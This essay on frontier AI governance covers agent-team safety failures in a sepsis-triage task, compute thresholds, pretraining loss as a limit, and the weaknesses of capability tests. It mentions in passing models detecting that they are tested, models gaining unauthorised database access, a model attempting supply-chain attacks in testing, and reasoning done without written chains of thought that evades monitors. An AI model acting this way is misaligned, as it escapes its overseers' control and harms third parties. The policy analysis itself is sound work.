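In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. A program that kept to the budget would therefore miss at least half the cases, so each program showed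 which goal its makers had favoured.

In one arrangement, a single agent built the whole program. In the other, a project manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave them to eight coders, who could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other strong Claude models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones.

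The researchers traced much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed the missed patients, and tried to fix the problem. Teams did all three less often than single agents did. Across the models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points, but by only 4 once the analysis took those three behaviours into account.

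The most reliable remedy was to name one coding agent as safety lead, with power to change any part of the program, and have the manager agent write a safety specification first. The Illinois auditors look for much the same remedy among a company's senior staff. Letting the agents chat or review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety.

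The size of the gap was hard to predict. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, about 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less. The study used only Claude models, and the model that annotated the sepsis transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which may have biased its judgments. The results do not show that teams are less safe in general, but they do show that a good result for one agent can be a bad guide to a team of the same agents. This is a problem for any rule based on testing a model alone. Testers could test teams too, but they would have to guess which teams customers will build.

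The study does not settle which camp is right. If a developer runs teams of agents to do its own research, the fault arises in the developer's organisation, but if a hospital puts together a team from agents it rents, the fault arises in the hospital's use of them.

### Danger in use

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for focusing on use in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adapt to new tools. They argue that a request to a model often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is harmful. The same persuasive email could be used to sell shoes or steal passwords. A mail provider can see the message going to a million strangers, so it is better placed to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put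 most defences downstream, such as in mail filters and banks, and make society more resilient to attacks.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, reached a related view in her 2024 criticism of compute thresholds, partly because developers can improve a model's performance after training without adding to the compute that the law counts.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues take a more moderate position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned. They consider thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and name the number of users, a measure of downstream impact, as an alternative to FLOP. They want legislators to decide first what a threshold is for, and to be able to change both the measure and its cutoff. They also recommend a system for reporting harms after release, since existing agencies could often act on the reports without new powers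 over AI. SB 53 includes incident reporting but has no threshold based on the number of users.

The number of users is a good measure of the risk of common, moderate harms. Suppose a chatbot with 200 million users gives one in a million of them advice that seriously injures them. It would injure 200 people, while the same fault in a model with 50,000 users would probably injure nobody. The number of users is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, because a model with 500 users is very dangerous if one of them is trying to spread a disease.

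Existing institutions can also enforce rules on use, whereas licensing of general models lacks such institutions. When a company sells software that reads scans, a medical regulator already has a defined product, an agreed kind of test and staff who can judge the results. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development* (Hoover Institution), calls regulation of AI applications broadly feasible and already under way, but says the global race to develop more capable systems weakens traditional regulation. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (American Enterprise Institute), thinks managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing frontier models, and that frontier developers cannot manage all the risk themselves.

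### Governing the running of a model

Some researchers would regulate inference, which is closer to use than training is but which officials can still measure. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one covers inference. A capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers immediately may take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. The second model would be far below either threshold.

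Ansari lists twenty ways to govern inference by monitoring it, verifying what a provider is running, or enforcing limits. Fifteen of them already have some technical basis in commercial use. A government could, for example, require cloud companies to know who their inference customers are, as banks must know theirs. This is harder for inference than for training, because a training customer rents thousands of chips for months, while inference consists of many small automated requests. Monitoring each request also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that recording one large training run does not.

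The readiness ratings are one researcher's judgment. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The ratings also assume a cooperative provider and a user of low or medium skill. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Anyone who can retrain a model can remove its built-in safeguards, and a small model on somebody's own computer never passes through a cloud company.

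### Misuse that nobody sees

Rules on how AI is used work best on people who have something to lose. A bank that uses AI to judge loans has a licence and an address, whereas somebody planning an attack has no reason to declare that they are using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that rules on models also struggle to stop a determined attacker, and that downstream defences work whatever tool the attacker used. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check the sequences customers request, whether or not a chatbot suggested them. This is a good reply where such a defence exists, but not for dangers that still lack one.

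Reports of harm also arrive only after somebody has suffered it, which is acceptable for a bad loan decision but not for an epidemic. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some faults, such as a tendency to deceive, would form during training, where the model's users could neither detect nor correct them. A rule on customers' use also doesn't cover what a developer does with a model before it has customers. According to *Trust but Verify*, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases in the year after SB 53 passed, which makes it harder to leave these dangers to the industries that use AI.

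Rules on uses can also be more burdensome than they appear. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required larger companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The definition was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Better drafting could fix much of this, for instance by covering only final decisions, but a rule on uses will always bind far more people than a rule on ten companies.

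### The five questions

| | Rule on companies | Rule on uses |
|---|---|---|
| What does it count? | Research spending or revenue | Users, reported harms, inference, or the kind of decision the AI affects |
| When? | Every year, whatever the company is building | Once somebody puts the system to work |
| Who counts? | The company's accountants | The businesses that use AI, their regulators, and cloud companies |
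| What follows? | Disclosure or audits, and possibly resident inspectors | Impact assessments, liability, or approval for one purpose |
| What falls outside? | Dangerous models from small firms | Internal use, hidden misuse, and faults that form in training |

A company rule has its clearest advantage on the third question. Ordinary financial auditors already check revenue, so an outsider can verify it far more easily than a FLOP total. Revenue also does not change with a model's design. Research spending is somewhat less settled, for the reasons given about shared chips.

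The fourth question favours use rules in ordinary cases. An official who finds that a tool for reading scans misses tumours can withdraw that tool and leave everything else running. Company rules give officials less precise options. An auditor may find that a developer's controls are weak, but that finding doesn't show which of its models to withhold.

Company rules and use rules each cover some cases that the other misses. A company rule applies to a large developer's internal models, which use rules miss, and a use rule applies to a small developer's customer if that customer is a hospital or a bank. Neither would stop a small laboratory from publishing the weights of a model that somebody then runs at home to plan an attack. A compute threshold would cover that laboratory only if the training run was large. A capability test could reveal the danger before publication, if a law required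 the laboratory to run one.

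## Does training compute still track capability?

A compute threshold works if few dangerous models fall below it. That was a reasonable assumption in 2023, when developers used nearly all their training compute for pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that it was becoming less reasonable, because governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as the leading companies turned to models that reason at length before they answer.

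Critics and defenders of thresholds agree that, with the same methods, more compute still gives a better model. They disagree about whether methods now differ so much, between years and between companies, that a FLOP total no longer identifies the models worth examining. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. The main problem it raises with monitoring clusters is distributed training, in which a developer spreads one large run over many small sites. That would hide the compute from inspectors without reducing it. Most of the new evidence concerns models below the threshold.

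### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, has improved for as long as researchers have tracked it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that the compute needed halved every nine months for image classifiers.

Language models are harder to track, because most benchmarks (standard tests) last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

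score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Capability, difficulty and slope are fitted to all the known scores, so models that never took the same test can be compared. GPT-4.5's estimated capability is 2.09 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 where GPT-4.5 scores 50%, GPT-5 should score σ(0.56), or about 64%. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 a year, so OpenAI made roughly a year's normal progress in six months, with a training run that was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

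Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate algorithmic efficiency, and put the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take

10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

three years from now. That is about a twentieth of the European threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the bill would drop to about $320,000. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in computation per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, which would bring the cost to roughly $150,000.

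The sixfold rate is uncertain. An earlier estimate, also led by Ho, was threefold a year, which would reduce 10^26 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. When Ho and colleagues checked the newer figure by direct observation, their estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and they called the method unreliable. Benchmark scores also reflect what developers do after pretraining, so the sixfold figure probably mixes better pretraining methods with gains from reinforcement learning. But even at threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls from 10^26 FLOP to below 10^25 in a little over two years, so the exact rate matters less to a regulator than it might seem.

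The sum also assumes that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one, which is often false. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one method saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. He guesses that companies measure the gain from new methods by estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match their newest model, then dividing by the compute that model used. In his illustration, last year's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match a model that took 3 × 10^25, a gain of about 3.3. At last year's smaller scale, the gain from the same new methods is 2.5.

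Davidson studies whether AI could speed up its own development on a fixed stock of chips, and he thinks this bias is small there because companies probably measure their progress every few months. The bias is likely to be larger in the three-year calculation, which takes gains measured on the biggest runs and applies them to a run 216 times smaller. The true requirement after three years is therefore probably higher than 4.6 × 10^23, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

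The calculation also assumes that the methods are free and available to everyone. In practice, companies find them through experiments that take a great deal of compute, then try to keep them secret. A start-up with $320,000 cannot reproduce today's best model in 2029 unless the methods have leaked or been published. The calculation therefore describes what a leading company could do with a small training run, and only sets an upper limit on what everyone else could do.

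Ho and colleagues describe each model's overall capability with a single number, which they admit is a simplification. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than that number predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. The compute needed for one dangerous skill, such as hacking, could fall much faster or more slowly than the average.

### Three problems with a single total

Developers now build models in more stages, and nobody knows how much capability a FLOP adds in each. In a 2025 article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argued that this is the real difficulty for compute thresholds. If better pretraining were the only change, it said, officials could deal with it by updating the threshold from time to time.

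The article's first objection is that a FLOP total gives every operation the same weight. OpenAI probably built o1, a model trained to reason, from GPT-4o with less than 10% additional training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, they scored 50% and 95%. In its database, Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so o1's total would be at most about 4.2 × 10^25. An official comparing the two totals would conclude that the models were nearly the same. Epoch AI thinks that the same extra compute would have made almost no difference if OpenAI had spent it on more pretraining. Some of o1's gain also came from inference compute, because it was allowed to reason for longer when it answered.

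R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a cleaner example. It scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 training steps. That stage used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, the compute used to train models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, reasoning training that started with a tenth of pretraining's compute would catch up within months, and its growth would then have to slow because the supply of chips is limited. After that, a law that counts the compute used for reinforcement learning would miss less of what makes models capable than it did in 2024.

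Epoch AI's next objection is that compute totals omit some of the computation behind a model. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the detailed outputs of a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A rule that counts only the student's training run would miss nearly all the compute behind its performance. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one.

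Developers also use models to write training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter of the pretraining compute, an unusually high share. The European definition counts the compute used to write such text, but the Biden order did not. Neither clearly counts the compute used by models that check and filter data, or by reward models that score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to such reward models.

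Developers can also save compute by enlarging a model they have already trained instead of starting again, a method called model expansion. Estimates of the saving range from 20 to 76%. With a 76% saving, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP to train takes 2.4 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold but still above the European one.

Epoch AI's last objection is that people use models with tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, gives a model access to files, databases and other programs, which makes it a far better programmer without further training. This weakens capability tests too, since testers have to guess which tools people will connect. But testers can at least try the model with good tools, whereas its FLOP total is the same with or without them.

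The article still describes compute thresholds as useful, for much the same reasons Heim and Koessler give. It also predicts that the most advanced abilities will keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute. Anthropic's disclosure about a year later is directly relevant to that prediction.

### What Anthropic's count includes

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation was that better methods had contributed more to recent progress than larger runs. He thought a developer with no limits on its internal research might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

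How much this proves depends on what Anthropic counted. Its figure covers a single training run and, according to the clarification relayed on LessWrong, includes reinforcement learning and other later stages. So the company did not get below 10^26 by leaving out the stage that matters most, but the public statements leave several other things unclear.

They do not settle whether the count includes the compute another model used to write training text, or a teacher model's compute. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, suspected that some of Anthropic's mid-sized Opus models had learned partly from the larger Mythos. He also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were probably resuming the pretraining of older models instead of starting each one from scratch. If so, the total depends on whether the company counts the earlier run. Under the European definition, some of these models could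 have a higher total than the one Anthropic had in mind.

The kind of operation also matters, because chips can work with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones. Nvidia's Rubin chips do about 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. Two runs with the same FLOP total can therefore represent rather different amounts of work, and Nesov noted that Anthropic did not specify which kind its figure counted.

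Outsiders cannot check the figure either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on compute totals that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to confirm them or detect that a relevant run was left out. Anthropic also had an interest in the argument, since it wanted to show that FLOP totals are a poor guide. But the claim is probably true in the sense Anthropic meant it, because a company subject to state laws with a threshold of 10^26 would be taking a serious risk by publishing a false total, and because the claim fits Epoch AI's independent finding about GPT-5.

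### Pretraining loss as a replacement

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that modern AI rests on training a very good compressor of text. Prediction and compression are the same skill, because a program that can guess the next fragment needs fewer bits to store it. Pretraining loss measures that skill, so it should show how much raw ability a developer has to work with.

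He wanted laboratories to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. Loss suits this purpose because it sums up broad ability in one number and does not run out of hard questions as benchmarks do. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a surprising drop might warn of untested abilities. Among older models, which had little later training, loss predicted performance better than either size or compute did.

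A loss limit would also still apply as algorithms become more efficient. If a new method lets a developer build the same model with a sixth of the compute, the FLOP total falls but the loss stays the same.

Along with the proposal, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for how well 13 models since GPT-3.5 predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those are perplexities of about 2.5 and 2.1. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that loss on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast, even without counting an unreleased model that reached 0.732.

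Some of the change in pace could come from how OpenAI took the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he notes that OpenAI used a small sample, as it admits, and changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into fragments, and changing it changes the average loss per fragment. If one tokenizer cuts a file into 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.9, the total loss is 225. A tokenizer that uses longer fragments might cut the same file into 200. If the model predicts the file as a whole equally well, the total is still 225, but the average is now 1.125. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, but not differences in the text itself. Anthropic's published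 losses, which run from 0.313 for the first Claude down to 0.225, come from a different sample of text than OpenAI's, so the two companies' losses cannot sensibly be compared.

A more basic objection is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns after it is measured. Kaplan answered Pachocki with figures that pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability measure that uses Ho and colleagues' method. 机器之心 reported the figures in detail.

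| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores were 22 points apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A FLOP threshold has much the same problem with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, for the same reason. The scores come from a company arguing its own case, but Ho and colleagues had already ranked the OpenAI models in the same order, with GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and o3 at 2.51. The table can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning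 from that of the extra compute that o1 and o3 use when they answer.

Improvements in loss and capability have also sped up at different times. The best score on the public version of the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in that period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but METR found that the index did not speed up as much.

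In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 change was a change at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models went through a similar doubling of pace in late 2025. He thinks the most natural explanation is that each company learned in turn to do reinforcement learning on a large scale. He may be right, but the data points are few and noisy, and Anthropic's loss was also falling faster by 2026. Either way, a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability, which makes it hard to choose the number at which a limit should start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

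Kaplan's other main objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. Towards the end of pretraining, they normally make each adjustment to the model smaller, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that schedule, or add a second training goal, without harming the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. Customers do not choose a model for its pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To look weak on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the scores, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie. Kaplan also warns that a loss limit would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning.

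Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite. An auditor would notice that at once. Larsen et al. worry more about ambiguous cases. For example, a company might have good reasons to start training its models to predict several text fragments at a time, and it would be unclear whether the old measure still applied. They think competent auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability came out.

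Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss as one part of a larger scheme. Pachocki had himself listed most of the obvious weaknesses, including that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could make the figures comparable fairly easily by writing a shared test sample. Reinforcement learning worries them more, because they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to turn one into an AI researcher better than any human. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent that.

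### Is a rough filter good enough?

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this, since they offered the threshold only as a rough filter. Ansari reviews the criticism and similarly concludes that training compute is useful as a first screen, but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

Nesov's guesses about Anthropic give this defence some support. He thought that Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. He estimated that the first Fable 5 model took about 3 × 10^26 and that better methods found in 2026 would cut this to about a third, so a new model of that quality would still need about 10^26. If he is right, the American threshold is roughly the least compute needed to match the strongest public models of mid-2026. But these are one commenter's estimates, and another year of sixfold efficiency gains would lower the requirement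 to about 1.7 × 10^25.

The disclosure is still a problem for the defence of compute thresholds as a filter, because Anthropic said that some of the models below 10^26 operations had pushed the frontier of capability. The main reason to examine a model just because it is large was that it might have abilities nobody has seen before, and models that push the frontier are the most likely to have them. The threshold therefore missed some of the models it was meant to catch, not just ordinary models that a filter can reasonably miss.

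Defenders of compute thresholds also say that compute remains a key input to AI, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But much of that compute goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning across many models, and only part of it into any one training run. Its importance is therefore a better reason to count a company's total compute, as a spending rule roughly does, than to count each model's.

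Their remaining answer is that officials can lower the threshold. Anthropic itself has called for 10^25 FLOP in place of 10^26. A tenfold cut would keep up for about 15 months if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it falls threefold. Officials would then have to keep cutting to cover the same capability. A European threshold that followed the sixfold estimate down from 10^25 would reach 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP in three years, less than half the 10^23 that the European Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

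The number of models above any fixed threshold is rising. In April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Starting from those counts, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81.

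The projection has developers spending about ten times as much compute in total on models ten times the size, so each tenfold band of size holds roughly the same number of models. The median count above 10^25 is therefore about double the median count above 10^26. Cutting the threshold again, to 10^24, would add perhaps another 80 models by 2028, and probably more, because the database behind the projection leaves out many smaller models. An office could easily handle 165 notifications over several years, but fully evaluating 165 models would be much harder, and most of them would be well behind the frontier.

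The forecast could be too high or too low. It includes models sold only in China, which European law would not cover, and leaves out models that other companies have modified, which the law might cover. It also rests on data from before developers scaled up reinforcement learning. If other companies are getting frontier results from smaller training runs, as Anthropic says it is, fewer models than forecast will pass 10^26, and a regulator could mistake the lower count for a sign of lower risk.

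Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. That yields a steady count of about 14 to 16 models a year, but one company's very large run would raise the threshold for everyone. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of one model to January 2027, and Nesov expected that model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A run that size would set the threshold at about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it.

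### The data that would settle it

The dispute depends on what share of the models with a given dangerous ability took less than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, which nobody outside the companies can calculate. If the share is small, the threshold is a good filter, even if it ranks the rest badly. Calculating the share would require each model's compute at every stage, including synthetic text and any teacher model, and the type of operation counted. It would also require results from the same weapons and hacking tests on every model, run with a fixed amount of inference compute. Public databases are not enough, since Epoch AI's totals leave out synthetic text.

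Two further measurements would help show where the fraction is heading. Davidson wants companies to publish how well their newest methods work at the previous year's scale, which would show how far today's gains carry over to smaller runs. Laboratories could also report their loss per character on a shared sample of text, along with a capability score measured after all training. That would show how much of each new model's gain came from pretraining.

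Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Lorica would also give AI's share of the research and the quality of monitoring at least as much attention as performance. These figures describe a company's research as a whole, so they would help little in deciding whether a particular model belongs above or below a threshold.

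Secrecy is the main obstacle. Companies have commercial reasons for it, but the numbers that show how a company trains good models cheaply would also help others to do the same. Anthropic gave this second reason for the cuts it made to METR's report in November. METR added that much of the evidence removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. But they were studying how fast AI is speeding up research, and counting which models fall below a threshold is much simpler. The EU's AI Office, which began sending developers formal requests for information in August, could ask for the figures in confidence.

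## Can tests find a dangerous capability before it does harm?

If training compute no longer identifies the models worth examining, regulators and companies have to rely more on tests of what a model can do. In most of these tests, testers ask a model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and clear it if it fails. But a model can fail at something it is able to do because its testers set it up badly, gave it too little time, or let it detect that it was being tested. Even a correct result for one model may be of little use in judging the next.

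A success is much easier to interpret, because a model that has broken into a network can certainly break into that one.

### How far to trust a cleared model

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and a test misses 30% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and the test misses 60 of them. It also clears 720 of the 800 harmless models, so 60 of the 780 cleared models, or 7.7%, are dangerous. If the test misses 60% of the dangerous models instead, 120 of the 840 cleared models are dangerous, or 14.3%.

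The share of new models that are dangerous matters just as much. If half are dangerous, the original test clears 150 dangerous models and 450 harmless ones, so a cleared model has a 25% chance of being dangerous. The same test therefore gives less reassurance as models become more capable and more of them are dangerous.

A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the original figures, 18 dangerous models and 648 harmless ones would pass both tests, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous would fall from 7.7% to 2.7%. But if both tests make the same mistakes, for instance because the same team wrote the same poor instructions for both, the chance stays at 7.7%.

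To measure how often tests miss dangerous models, researchers would need a set of models they knew to be dangerous independently of the tests. Nobody has one, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows how tests go wrong but not how often.

### What later users can get out of a model

The Last Ones, a hacking test run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a small company with weak defences. The first model to finish it was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose results AISI published in April 2026. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and at that limit scores were still rising with the number of tokens used. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from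 just four months ago*, so a serious criminal could afford far more.

Repeated failures also don't show that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails 12 times out of 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, since a model with that rate would fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

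A model can change while its name stays the same. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones six times, up from three. The increase could be luck, because the second of two equally good models would do at least that much better nearly one time in five. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely. Anyone relying on the first results would have underestimated the model Anthropic had a few weeks later.

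AISI thinks its tests may slightly underestimate what open-weight models, which anyone can download, can do, because it did not tune the models for the tests. A slight underestimate matters more for these models because people can keep improving the tools around a downloaded model for years.

Critics suspected that METR's standard setup for AI agents was holding models back, but METR found no significant difference when it tried Claude Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code, according to an update to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. So the gap between what tests measure and what models can do may be small when testers already use decent tools. It is probably larger when testers cap spending, and they can reduce that part of the gap by paying for longer runs.

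### Tests that run out

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The failures put an upper limit on the estimate.

By April 2026 METR had too few tasks that the best models failed. Its hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, and the best models could already do some of them. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

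Mythos Preview was even harder to measure. METR tested an early version during a limited period in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR described this as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". The interval runs from one working day to seven, so the estimate doesn't help a developer show that its model can't do a week of research unaided.

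Time horizon estimates could also be too high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines uncertainty about how long tasks take people. One approach suggests that correcting for this would reduce the time horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the right correction might be anything from nothing to 60%. A 30% reduction would lower a 16-hour time horizon to about 11 hours.

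General tests can also become too easy to tell strong models apart. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when it opened in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Mathematics is not a dangerous skill, but developers use general tests to decide which models need closer examination. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a common shortcut in which a developer treats a new model as safe if it scores consistently lower than an older one already judged safe. This shortcut stops working for the strongest models once they all score close to 100%.

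The same has happened with tests of hacking. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that models were surpassing the available benchmarks just before a 1 August deadline for new American testing standards. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra has since got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. A standard that named ExploitBench would have gone out of date within months.

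The same model nearly exhausted a set of tasks that measures the length of problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives only a rough range, from 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. This matters to anyone who monitors models by reading their written reasoning.

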